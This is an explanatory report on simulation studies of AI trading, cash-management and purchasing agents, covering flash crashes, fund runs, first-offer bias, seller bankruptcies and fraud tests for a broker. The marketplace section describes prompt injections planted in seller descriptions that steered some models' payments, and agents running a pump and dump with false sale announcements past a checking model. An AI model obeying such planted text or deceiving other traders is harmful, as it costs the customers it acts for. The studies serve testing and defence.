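Wang and Saxena tested three controls that the published designs lack. An order freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Hard limits cap each holding at 300 shares and stop any agent that has lost 3% of a full position. A second-source rule lets agents act on a headline only if another source confirms it. The freeze and the hard limits run in ordinary code, without waiting for the model. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

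| Setting | False headline | Ordinary large sale | Shock like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The second-source rule does not help with price shocks, because the agents are reacting to the price. It can also fail when one outlet copies another. When half of 400 agents did not have the rule, the headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs. Checking only the name of the source would probably have let all four historical hoaxes through, since they came from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

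Hard limits alone do not always prevent a sharp price drop after a headline, because agents sell before any of them has lost 3%. The price still fell by 5% or more in 6% of runs.

The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on what happens when an agent reaches it. Here the limit stopped the agent from trading. When Wang and Saxena instead used a stop-loss that sold the position at the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Each round of forced sales pushed more agents past their thresholds, as stop-loss orders did on a smaller scale in 2010 and as withdrawals do in a run on a fund. The stop-loss orders in this test bypassed the freeze, so the freeze could not prevent the collapse.

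Freezing orders can interrupt trading even in quiet markets. Judging from the simulation's noise settings, a fall of about 23 cents is enough to trigger a freeze, and two agents selling close together can cause one that large. Gemini agents trade often, and 400 of them triggered 2.4 freezes an hour without any shock. Each freeze lasted ten minutes, so the agents could not place orders for 24 minutes of the hour. A less sensitive trigger reduced the rate to 1.5 freezes an hour. DeepSeek agents caused 0.6 freezes an hour with the more sensitive trigger and 0.2 with the less sensitive one.

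The runs in which the bad news was true suggest that a freeze also doesn't harm customers by stopping their agents from selling a share that deserves to fall, at least when it drops only once. Without controls, the agents' customers ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than investors who held on, because many agents sold below the share's new value. With the freeze and the hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of that value. The study did not include a company whose value keeps falling for hours or days, which is a harder case.

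The controls also covered every agent in the simulated market, but a broker can freeze only its own agents. It should therefore repeat the test with the controls on for a third or half of the agents and see how its customers fare while the other agents keep selling. Conventional trading algorithms in the United States and the European Union already have to operate under similar limits.

### How sturdy the result is

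Wang and Saxena reran the simulation with one setting changed at a time. The table shows some of the results for DeepSeek agents. Each row uses 30 seeds, except those for the mixture of models and the investor types, which use 50.

| Change | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Shock like 2010, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| No thinning of liquidity | 0% | 100% | 13.4% |
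| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 8.6% (4.6% without agents) |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor in the prompts | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Each agent decides every 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |

The number of agents needed to crash the market changes, but a large enough group still crashes it. Mixing the three models hardly helps with the headline because all three sell in response to it. Giving agents different investor types helps because the long-term savers and value investors hold their positions, but the trend-following type made even Luna agents sell into a falling market.

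Having agents decide at different times helped most, because it spread their orders over a longer period. Only 13% of headline runs with 400 agents then ended in a crash, although 97% of those with 600 agents still did. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders also prevented crashes with 200 agents, but not with 400. The broker can make both changes in its own software at little cost. Both raise the number of agents the market can handle, but neither removes the danger of a crash.

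The agents in most runs followed a table of probabilities, so real models might have behaved differently once the price began to move. To check this, Wang and Saxena had Luna itself make every decision in the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, 9 of 10 runs ended in a crash, the same as with the table, and with 400 agents all five runs did.

The value traders never pull back, while many real buyers did in 2010, which makes the simulation too gentle. Most of the other simplifications make it too harsh. Every customer owns the same thinly traded share, no person intervenes, and the agents receive one unsourced headline that they can't investigate. An agent that can search the news might wait for confirmation, as Luna said it wanted to do with the Pentagon report. The broker has to test with its own agents and tools whether such an agent would still hold once the price has dropped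 4%.

### Setting up the broker's crash test

The broker can start with its own order records, before running any model. For each share, the earlier arithmetic gives a rough limit on how many agents can hold it safely:

agents = shares absorbed per second per dollar × tolerable fall in dollars × seconds per decision cycle ÷ shares per agent

If buyers absorb 800 shares a second for each dollar of mispricing, the broker accepts a $2 fall, agents decide once a minute, and each holds 50 shares, the limit is 800 × 2 × 60 ÷ 50 = 1,920 agents. The number of customers holding the same lightly traded share matters more than the total number of customers. Crashes became common in Wang and Saxena's market at about half the calculated limit, so the simulations should start at perhaps a third of the limit and add agents until the price crashes.

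The tester then exposes the most crowded shares to new false headlines, true bad news and a large outside sale, each in a normal market and in one where buyers have already pulled back. In a comparison run, scripted traders should sell the same number of shares more slowly, to separate the effect of speed from that of size. The broker should also include its customers' existing stop-loss orders, which a test of the agents alone would leave out. In the simulation, automatic sales of this kind did more damage than any decision by the language models.

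## Testing for runs on shared funds

If the broker's shared cash fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay the agents that withdraw, the loss falls on the customers whose agents stay. An agent that expects others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw first, even if it thinks the fund is sound.

### Why a sound bank can fail

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of this problem in 1983. Suppose 15 depositors each put $1 into a bank, which keeps $3 in cash and lends out $12. The bank gets back the $12 with a little interest if it waits for the loans to be repaid, but only $6 if it sells them in a hurry. In a run it can therefore pay out only $9 of the $15 it owes.

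The cash covers the first three withdrawals. After that, the bank gives up $2 in loans for every $1 it pays out. If six depositors leave, it has $6 in loans left for the other nine, or about 67 cents each. If nine leave, the last six get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to stay should stay and collect the interest, while one who expects a rush should leave at once, so either expectation comes true if everyone shares it.

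Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, object that the model cannot say which of the two outcomes will occur. A sandbox test can show which one a given group of agents tends to produce. The tester first needs to know how much the fund can pay out before those who stay begin to lose money. Ignoring interest, this is

safe withdrawals = (assets + cash ÷ p − deposits) ÷ (1 ÷ p − 1)

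where p is the price the fund gets for a dollar of assets in a hurried sale. For the bank, this gives (12 + 6 − 15) ÷ (2 − 1) = $3. A fund that can sell its assets at 98 cents on the dollar also starts to lose money after $3, but much more slowly. If it has just 10 cents of spare assets, it can safely pay out $7.90. The same 10 cents would raise the bank's figure only to $3.10.

Agents that manage cash for many customers recreate the bank's problem and speed it up. Many people leave their savings where they are because moving them takes effort. An agent can check the fund every minute and withdraw the whole balance in a second, and its job is to protect one customer. Agents that share a model and see the same figures may also decide to leave at the same moment, just as they sold on the same headline. Even without agents, depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley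 Bank in one day in March 2023, as Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) note in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*.

### Seven models in three fragile settings

Fu and colleagues built FRAIL, a set of three simulated settings in which each agent's choice changes the finances the others face. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and one model each from Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Each model played five episodes per setting. In the baseline, agents could not communicate and saw the state of the finances one round late.

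| Setting | Choice | Baseline failures |
|---|---|---|
| Bank run: 15 depositors, 12 rounds | Stay or withdraw | 27 of 35 (77%) |
| Debt rollover: 8 lenders, 7 rounds | Extend a loan that has come due, or demand repayment | 29 of 35 (83%) |
| Crowdfunding: 15 backers, 9 rounds | Pledge, wait or withdraw a pledge | 8 of 35 (23%) |

FRAIL's bank is much sturdier than the textbook one. It sells assets at 85 cents on the dollar and fails only if depositors withdraw more than 8.48 of the 15 units. Depositors who stay receive 1.114 units each if the bank survives. If nine leave and it fails, the remaining six get about 0.82 each. On these figures, staying has the higher expected payout for an agent that thinks the bank has at least a 61% chance of surviving.

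The borrower in the debt setting is more vulnerable to a run. Two loans come due in the first round, but its assets don't start to pay until the fourth, and selling them early brings in 70 cents on the dollar. By the study's figures, the borrower is slightly insolvent if both of the first two lenders demand repayment. In 26 of the 29 failures, it defaulted before its first assets paid out.

Crowdfunding is less risky because backers get a refund if the project attracts fewer than 14 pledges. Waiting only delays the project. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for five of the eight failures.

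Success in one setting did not predict success in another. The DeepSeek model survived all five bank runs, more than the other six models combined, but failed all five debt rollovers. The broker therefore can't approve a model for one kind of fund based on a good result with another.

### Promises that the software enforces

Fu and colleagues then gave the agents three ways to commit their money. With paid commitments, the bank offers depositors a bonus for promising to stay. With centralised agreements, the bank asks for the same promise without offering a bonus, and a depositor can leave after one round's notice. With participant-led coalitions, depositors form their own group. Members see how much the others have committed and can vote to announce the total, and leaving takes three rounds. The borrower and the project's founder can use equivalent arrangements. The software always blocks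 a committed agent from withdrawing.

| Successful episodes out of 35 | Baseline | Paid | Centralised | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Debt rollover | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Crowdfunding | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

Coalitions reduced bank failures to 26%, but they beat centralised agreements by only one episode. When Fu and colleagues reran four of the models under harsher conditions, coalitions saved the bank in 15 of 20 episodes and centralised agreements in 6. But in debt rollover, centralised agreements succeeded 16 times and coalitions 5 times.

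Every depositor can leave the bank in the first round, so a mechanism has to win over many of them quickly. Coalitions did this best, with an average of 6.35 units committed in that round. In the debt setting, only two lenders can leave at first and the borrower knows who they are, so asking them directly may be enough. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

In a run, the bank must count bonuses as debts as soon as it promises them, which brings it closer to insolvency, so it offered few. In crowdfunding, paying the backers produced the most launches, but projects launched sooner under the other two mechanisms.

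Early commitment works partly by limiting how much depositors can withdraw. The bank fails after losing 8.48 units, so once depositors have locked in the other 6.52, it can't fail while the lock holds. Commitment also seems to help by making the remaining depositors more confident. Uncommitted depositors estimated their chance of withdrawing in a given round at about 20% when there was a coalition, while in the baseline this estimate rose towards 53%.

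Fu and colleagues report that, across all bank-run and debt episodes, 82% succeeded when agents committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the models, since those that commit early might have stayed anyway.

The simulated depositors also never need their money for anything else, whereas the broker's customers keep cash in the fund to pay bills. A lock that prevents a run could therefore make them miss a rent payment.

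### What the failure rates measure

Fu and colleagues chose figures so that agents would succeed comfortably if they coordinated but failure would be likely if they didn't, so the 77% failure rate does not estimate how often a real bank would fail. The figures don't fully explain the failures, though. In an easier rerun, where the bank could lose about 11.5 of its 15 units, it still failed in 17 of 20 episodes. That rerun left out the DeepSeek and MiniMax models, which had produced seven of the eight baseline survivals.

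The decision procedure also made runs more likely. Each depositor stated a percentage chance of withdrawing, and the software used it to draw a new outcome every round. An agent that states 7% every round has a 1 − 0.93¹² = 58% chance of withdrawing within 12 rounds. If all 15 agents do this, an average of 8.7 will withdraw, enough to bring down the bank. The models' stated chances were often much higher than 7%, so many withdrawals did reflect the agents' choices. A tester should still have agents choose directly between staying and withdrawing, and compare the results.

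The baseline doesn't show whether agents would still run on the fund if they could talk to each other. The three mechanisms don't show this either, because each combines new information with a binding lock. Letting agents exchange promises that nobody enforces would separate the effect of the information from the effect of the lock.

Each episode also used copies of a single model, while the broker's customers choose between two. If seven of the 15 depositors used the DeepSeek model and never withdrew, the bank would survive whatever the other eight did. But the DeepSeek agents might withdraw once they saw the others doing so, and only a test with both models would show whether they would.

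Each model played five episodes, so a model that failed every time could still have a true failure rate as low as 57%. There were no human players, so the results don't show that agents are more likely to run than people. The 77% measures how often copies of one model, unable to communicate, abandoned a bank that could have paid them all.

### Learning to run from a healthy fund

Agents that learn from their own results can run for a different reason. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), which the European Central Bank published in May, summarizes simulations from a longer paper, *Ex Machina*. One of the four researchers works at the bank, but the views are their own. The full paper describes a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw $1 each before the fund's investments pay off. The fund has to sell $1.25 of assets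 for every $1 it pays out early. The researchers filled the 30 places with either Q-learning algorithms, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments, or copies of the language model DeepSeek R1.

The learning algorithms coordinated well as long as the fund's return was certain. When the researchers added a risk of default without changing the average return, the algorithms nearly always left the fund, even when it was strong.

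Suppose the fund pays $2 with an 80% chance and nothing otherwise. If everyone stays, staying pays $1.60 on average, while leaving always pays $1. In the study, each default lowers the algorithm's estimate of the value of staying by a tenth, so five defaults in a row take it from $1.60 to $0.94. The chance of five in a row is about 1 in 3,000, but training lasts 500,000 episodes. After such a run, the algorithm prefers to leave and seldom corrects its estimate, just as the learning traders gave up on profitable large orders. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

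The language models made a single decision without any training, and default risk hardly affected their choices. They all left a weak fund and all stayed in a strong one. They split when the fund was of middling strength, where either choice is right if the others make it too. Although all the copies had received the same prompt, some expected the rest to stay, while others assumed an even chance of that or planned for the worst case.

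Giving each copy a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength made the copies' reasoning more uniform. Every copy then assumed that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some cutoff. According to the bulletin, private estimates lead language models to take the same action, but in one example from the full paper, 16 copies left and 14 stayed because their estimates fell on different sides of the cutoff. The number of copies that left became easier to predict, but that doesn't make the fund safe, because agents just below the cutoff still leave a fund that would have paid them more if everyone had stayed.

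These results fit with FRAIL's better than they first appear to, because FRAIL's bank is also in the middle range, where both outcomes are possible. The mutual fund game ends after one decision, so a split is the final result. In FRAIL, the next round starts with a weaker bank and a public record of withdrawals, so a split can grow into a run.

### Panic that spreads through messages

Rajan and Ruaño studied how a run spreads from one bank to another. They modelled Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a smaller regional bank, with 50 depositors each. Each depositor, simulated with GPT-4.1 mini, decided whether to withdraw and could write a short post, which connected depositors read in the next round. The researchers based the connections between depositors on Twitter activity during the 2023 banking crisis.

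They then removed the links between banks one at a time, with 20 runs per setting. First Republic never failed without any links. It failed in 4 runs when the only link was customers with accounts at both large banks, and in 1 run when the only link was the message network. With both links it failed in 13 runs, and adding a general spillover of bad news raised that to 17. Testing each link separately would have missed most of the risk.

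The evidence about language models is weaker. The paper gives detailed results for only one run with language-model depositors, in which Silicon Valley Bank failed after losing 30% of its deposits and First Republic after losing 40%. Those figures follow largely from the simulation's rules, which let each bank pay out at most 10% per round and closed the two banks once withdrawals passed 25% and 35%. A bank that pays out the maximum every round therefore fails at exactly 30% or 40%.

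The prompt also told depositors that they were more likely to withdraw if their neighbours were worried or many people had just withdrawn. Because the contagion was partly written into the prompt, it does not count as emergent behaviour. When Rajan and Ruaño replaced the language model with a simple formula, the overall pattern stayed the same. They argue that their simulation matches the real crisis better than economic theory does. They say the theory predicts that nearly everyone would withdraw, but the formula they print for it predicts almost no withdrawals.

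| | Fu and colleagues | Anand and colleagues | Rajan and Ruaño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Up to 12 rounds | One, after training for the learning algorithms | Up to 50 rounds |
| Communication | None, or enforced commitments | None | Free-text posts |
| Compared with | The same agents under other rules | Economic theory | A laboratory experiment and the 2023 crisis |

The FRAIL bank and the simulated Silicon Valley Bank have the same asset return, fire-sale price and proportion of cash, so they are not independent tests. The two studies still suggest that communication can have opposite effects. Posts about withdrawals spread alarm, while a verified total of committed money calmed agents that had not yet committed. Whether a communication channel helps probably depends on what agents can send through it and whether other agents can trust what they receive.

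### Setting up the broker's run test

The broker can use the formula to calculate how much its fund can safely pay out, based on the fund's real cash, assets and sale prices. The tester then reduces the fund's spare assets step by step until the agents run. If they run while the fund could still pay everyone in full, even if it had to sell assets in a hurry, they are misreading its accounts, and a clearer statement of its holdings may help. If they run only when a rush would cause losses, their reasoning may be sound, and the fund needs a larger reserve or a limit on total outflow.

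The test also needs to include ordinary withdrawals. Many customers pay rent on the first of the month, and an agent that sees a fifth of the fund withdrawn in one morning may mistake this for a run. The tester should repeat the simulation of that morning with different shares of agents running each of the two models, with and without messages between agents, and with the fund's balance published every minute or once a day.

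Agents that adjust to past results need a longer test. The tester can give them one small loss early, then a long period without losses, and see whether they ever put money back into the fund.

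## Testing marketplaces for bias, price collapse and fraud

A payment agent that chooses between suppliers can waste its customer's money even when the market is calm. It may accept the first quote that arrives, believe a false description, or pay a seller that has already cheated other customers under another name. The suppliers' agents can also undercut one another until most of them are bankrupt.

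### Agents on both sides of a purchase

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which language-model agents act for both customers and businesses. The customers want a Mexican meal or a building contractor, and each purchase takes four steps:

1. The customer's agent searches a catalogue and gets a list of businesses with short descriptions.
2. It writes to some of them to ask about prices and anything the description leaves out, such as parking.
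3. A business's agent answers and can send a formal proposal with items and prices.
4. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. All the data are invented, and the researchers ran each setting five times.

Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase is worth nothing. The customer's gain is this value minus the price paid. If the items cost $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 at a suitable restaurant gains $22, while one who pays $18 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating loses $18. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers.

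When the software gave each agent the three best matches, the top models came close to the highest possible welfare. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, though most commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignoring the other requirements.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal setting. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was. Contacting more businesses doesn't solve the problem by itself, since Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and its welfare still dropped from about 1,700 to 1,350, according to Microsoft's blog post *Magentic Marketplace*. Bansal and colleagues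 suspect that contacting many unsuitable businesses brings in poor proposals early, and that agents tend to accept early proposals.

### The advantage of answering first

A separate test measured this tendency with three competing proposals. The table shows which proposal the agents accepted, from the results that Microsoft published.

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
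| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responds first. The advantage was smallest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, where the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage. All these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so there were probably about 15 purchases per model and market. The preference for the first proposal is clear, but its exact size is uncertain because one more sale by the third business would halve some of the ratios.

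The bias gives sellers a reason to compete on speed rather than price or quality. Suppose a job costs each of three suppliers $80. A slow supplier that charges $90 has its proposal arrive third and wins 7 jobs in 100, for a profit of $70. A fast supplier that charges $110 wins 80 jobs, for a profit of $2,400, if the agents find $110 acceptable. The slow supplier gains little from lowering its price or improving its work, since few agents will look at its offer. It would do better to spend money on answering sooner, even if that means sending a proposal before it has understood the request.

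It is less clear from this test whether the bias also costs customers money. The three businesses were identical in a related test of search order, and if they were also identical here, an agent lost nothing by taking the first offer. To measure any loss, a tester should make the last offer the best one.

Studies disagree about how much the order of offers on a page, as distinct from the order in which they arrive, affects leading models. Bansal and colleagues found that the best models chose almost evenly among the positions in a list of search results. But *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a shopping benchmark, ACES, in which Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini made 77% of their choices from the top half of the page. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports a strong preference for the first option.

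*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 hotel bookings and repeated each booking with the order of the options reversed. Five small or older models chose the first option 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it was. The other 23 passed, but the pass mark was lenient. One model that passed still chose the first option 80.7% of the time. With two options, that rate requires choosing the first option in both orders for at least 61% of the bookings.

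Reversing the order also shows what a model prefers once the effects of position cancel out. On the same two-option bookings, GPT-5.4 spent an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini, a small open model, spent $393. Preferences also differed by model size within a family. GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 for one more point in the review score, while the smallest version would pay $500. Two of the broker's customers could make the same request and get quite different bills because they had picked different models.

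Training may reduce the habit of settling early. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained selling agent received three similar opening bids and negotiated only with the highest bidder, at $10.50. That buyer could pay up to $25.40, while another could have paid $40.11. After training, the agent first offered all three buyers its list price of $34.99.

### Sellers that undercut one another into bankruptcy

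Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) ran two experiments at Princeton University for *Agent Bazaar*. In the first, five firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 per unit of stock and $2 a day in overhead. Every day, it sets its price and buys stock. About 30 customers come each day, and each buys from the cheapest of a few randomly chosen firms. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market permanently.

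When each customer compared three firms, 87% of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt, but none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The survivors then raised their prices to an average of 3.4 times cost for Gemini and 3.7 times for GPT-5.4, compared with 1.9 times for Sonnet. A tester who looked only at the final prices might think the sellers had colluded from the start.

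Bankruptcies increased when customers compared more firms. Much of this follows from the rules of the market. With five firms at different prices, the expected shares of sales are:

| Firms each customer compares | Cheapest firm | Second cheapest | Third | Fourth and fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% each |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A firm can't win customers by undercutting if each customer sees only one price, but if each sees all five, a firm that charges one cent more than the cheapest sells nothing that day and still pays its overhead. Karten and colleagues suggest that firms also price more aggressively when they see more of their competitors' prices, but the experiment varied what customers saw, so it doesn't isolate that effect.

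The simulation also taxes each firm's cash at 5%, charged daily under the study's formula, so a firm that did no business would use up its $500 in about 51 days. The tax makes it hard to build up savings in good weeks, and real suppliers face no comparable charge. The bankruptcy rates are therefore useful for comparing models, but they are weak evidence of how often real sellers would fail.

Even the comparison is rough, because each setting had only three seeds. The 87% is 13 of 15 firms across three runs. For Sonnet, three runs without a bankruptcy would still be compatible with a 63% chance of at least one bankruptcy per run.

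The proposed remedy is a "stabilising firm", an agent prompted to keep its prices above its costs, not to follow competitors' price cuts, and to buy only the stock it expects to sell. It also reviews its best past days before deciding. When customers saw one price each, having three stabilising firms among the five cut bankruptcies to 13–20%. When customers compared three firms, bankruptcies among Gemini firms fell to 7% only when all five had the prompt. GPT-5.4 did no better with three stabilising firms than with none.

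When customers compared all five firms, bankruptcies stayed above 65% for every model, even when every firm had the prompt. The table of sales shares suggests that this happens because a firm gets no customers if it holds its price while another charges slightly less. In the markets that became stable, prices settled at 1.45 to 2.69 times cost. A broker that tries this remedy should also run the tests for price-fixing, since sellers that all refuse to undercut one another may keep prices high.

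### False descriptions and false names

Fraud can start with the text a seller writes about itself. Bansal and colleagues added false claims to one business's description, including invented awards, fake reviews and warnings of food poisoning at competitors, and counted its sales. In other runs, they added a prompt injection, text written to look like an instruction to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all of these manipulations, while GPT-4o and two small open models often gave every payment to the business with the planted instruction. The invented awards and reviews also worked on the small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the most aggressive instruction, which claimed an emergency and accused competitors of crimes.

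In the second experiment by Karten and colleagues, the lies are harder to see because one deceiver poses as several sellers. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. The deceiver controls three, six or nine of the sellers and gives them different writing styles. Each of its cars is in poor condition and worth $5,000, but it advertises them as being in better condition. Buyers rate each seller after a purchase. When fewer than 30% of the last ten ratings for one of the deceiver's sellers are positive, the deceiver replaces that seller with a new identity that starts with a reputation of 80%.

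With three false sellers, the deceiver took less than 5% of the market's revenue from each of the three buyer models. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, a small share for three-quarters of the sellers, so the buyers were already cautious. They also bought less, with bids falling from about ten per round to six. Part of that drop may reflect supply, because the number of honest sellers fell from nine to three. The false sellers' reputations fell to 40% or 50% while the honest ones stayed near 100%, but buyers did not use this difference consistently.

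A "sceptical guardian" prompt instructed buyers to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed condition, and the description with the seller's reputation. With six false sellers, it cut the deceiver's revenue share by roughly 30% and moved buyers from a heavy average loss to near break-even. It did not stop the fraud, partly because buyers can learn little from the reputation of a newly created identity.

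Karten and colleagues then retrained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, rewarding it for good results in both markets. In the first market, the trained firm raised the survival rate of the ordinary firms it competed with from 0% to 68%. But each training run lasted only 32 days, and a firm that bought and sold nothing would also have survived that long if the starting cash and tax were the same as in the main experiment. In the car market, training raised the detection of false sellers only from 88% to 92%. The trained buyer bought from honest sellers just 17% to 33% of the time, so some of its success came from general caution. It also trained against fixed copies of the original model, not against a deceiver that adapts.

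The retrained model scored 0.79 on an "Economic Alignment Score" devised by Karten and colleagues, the highest of 20 models. The same model scored 0.47 before retraining, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60. The researchers also used this score to grade the model during training, which they did for none of its competitors, so the ranking partly shows that the model learned what they rewarded. The score averages four parts: price stability and firm survival together, fraud detection, market survival, and profit. None of these measures what customers pay, so a cartel with steady high prices would do well on three of the four.

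### Requests that pass one at a time

A payment system usually checks one request at a time, but a fraud may consist of several requests that each look ordinary. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated crypto exchange with ten agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents could trade, send messages and issue their own tokens. In four of the eight runs, a second language model checked each financial request and allowed, flagged or blocked it. A flag left a record but did not stop the request, and the second model did not check messages.

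Each run had 72 rounds. One run produced a pump and dump, in which the owners of an asset talk up its price and then sell.

| Round | What happened | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent called GoldenWhale creates a token, MOON, keeps 35 million and privately asks CryptoGuru to promote it | Flagged |
| 2 | CryptoGuru buys some, publicly predicts a three- to fivefold rise and privately plans its exit | Flagged |
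| 2 | HappyTrader buys 1.8 million after reading the promotion | Allowed |
| 3 | GoldenWhale and CryptoGuru try to sell and announce that they have sold | Both blocked |
| 49–52 | GoldenWhale tries to sell four more times | All blocked |
| 53 | GoldenWhale makes another request, and its 35 million tokens are gone by the end of the round | Flagged |

The announcements in round 3 were false, since both balances were unchanged, but HappyTrader sold half its tokens after reading them. The sales had been blocked, but the messages still influenced other agents. A similar request also passed later, even though five attempts by GoldenWhale had been blocked.

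Across the four runs with checks, the checking model labelled 2,878 of 5,435 requests as possible misconduct and blocked 503 of those 2,878 (17.5%). It blocked 45.8% of the requests it labelled as pump and dump, but only 11.2% of those it labelled as coordinated manipulation. The labels are the model's own and may be wrong, so these figures do not measure its accuracy. The lower rate for coordinated manipulation is consistent with the fact that the model had access to the request, the requesting agent's memory and a few of that agent's messages, but not to other agents' messages.

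The prompts told GoldenWhale to launch a token, recruit the promoter and sell later, and named MOON as an example, so the scheme was not emergent behaviour. Li and colleagues do not claim that anyone lost money. HappyTrader's cash fell by about $4,000 in the round when it bought and rose by about $4,100 when it sold half.

However, an agent can learn to manipulate other traders without such a prompt, as Byrd describes in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025). In this experiment, a trading program chose how many shares to buy or sell and how positive a social media post should be. A language model wrote the post, and another simulated trader bought or sold according to the mood of the posts it read. The program had no information about what its two choices meant and learned only from its profits. It made an average of about $803 a day with the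 posts, 50% more than the $533 it made without them, and the other trader's losses grew by 14%. Li and colleagues build on another paper by Byrd, *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025).

The size of that gain is uncertain because profits varied widely. If the 180 trials in each setting were independent, the 95% margin of error on the $270 difference would be nearly $390. Byrd also measured profits on the same market data used to train the program. Other work reports similar results, however. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) cites a 2020 simulation in which an evolving trading strategy developed a pump and dump against trend-following traders. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that learning algorithms can manipulate prices for their own profit.

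To recognise a pump and dump, reviewers must connect who controlled the asset, who promoted it, who bought because of the promotion, and whether the organisers later sold or tried to sell. Li and colleagues require all four before they use the label. Reviewers therefore need the messages, each account's holdings over time, and a record of every request and whether it was allowed. The record should include blocked requests because they show what an agent was trying to do.

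The records should also share an identifier that links a request to the resulting change in the ledger. Li and colleagues' records lacked such a link and the exchange's replies, so the researchers could see GoldenWhale's tokens disappear in round 53 but could not prove that the flagged request had moved them.

### Tests for a payment agent

The broker can turn these findings into four changes to its test market.

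| Change | Settings to run | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the offers | Every order of three offers, both on one page and arriving minutes apart | Share of purchases that go to the first offer; money lost when the best offer is last |
| Add sellers | 3, 10, 30 and 100 sellers, with customers comparing a few or all of them | Customers' gain as a share of the best possible; bankrupt sellers; prices after they leave |
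| Add false identities | One deceiver with 0, 3, 6 or 9 accounts | Money paid to the deceiver; sales that honest sellers lose |
| Follow the money | Planted frauds and harmless sequences that resemble them | Frauds caught from single requests and from the whole sequence; false alarms |

A shuffling test needs more than 15 purchases. An unbiased agent should choose each of three identical offers a third of the time, but with 15 independent purchases the 95% margin is about plus or minus 24 percentage points. With 100 purchases it falls to about 9. The tester can also hold all quotes until a deadline and then show them together in random order. If the bias disappears, the agent was biased because it did not wait for all the quotes, and the broker can fix that in ordinary software.

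When adding sellers, the tester should use realistic costs and run the market for several simulated months. A short test may end while firms are still covering losses with their starting cash, so customers will appear to benefit from low prices that cannot last.

Tests of false identities should keep the number of honest sellers constant as the deceiver adds accounts. Otherwise, sales could fall simply because there are fewer honest sellers. Some false sellers should behave honestly until they have a good reputation and then start cheating. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* includes questions about whether a seller's agent would sell poor goods before buyers can see its history, or in the last round before its reputation is deleted. The tester can ask the agent these questions and then create both situations, because its actions may differ from its answers. The same runs can include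 false claims and planted instructions in product descriptions and invoices. Running the tests with and without identity checks and payee limits will show how much fraud those controls prevent.

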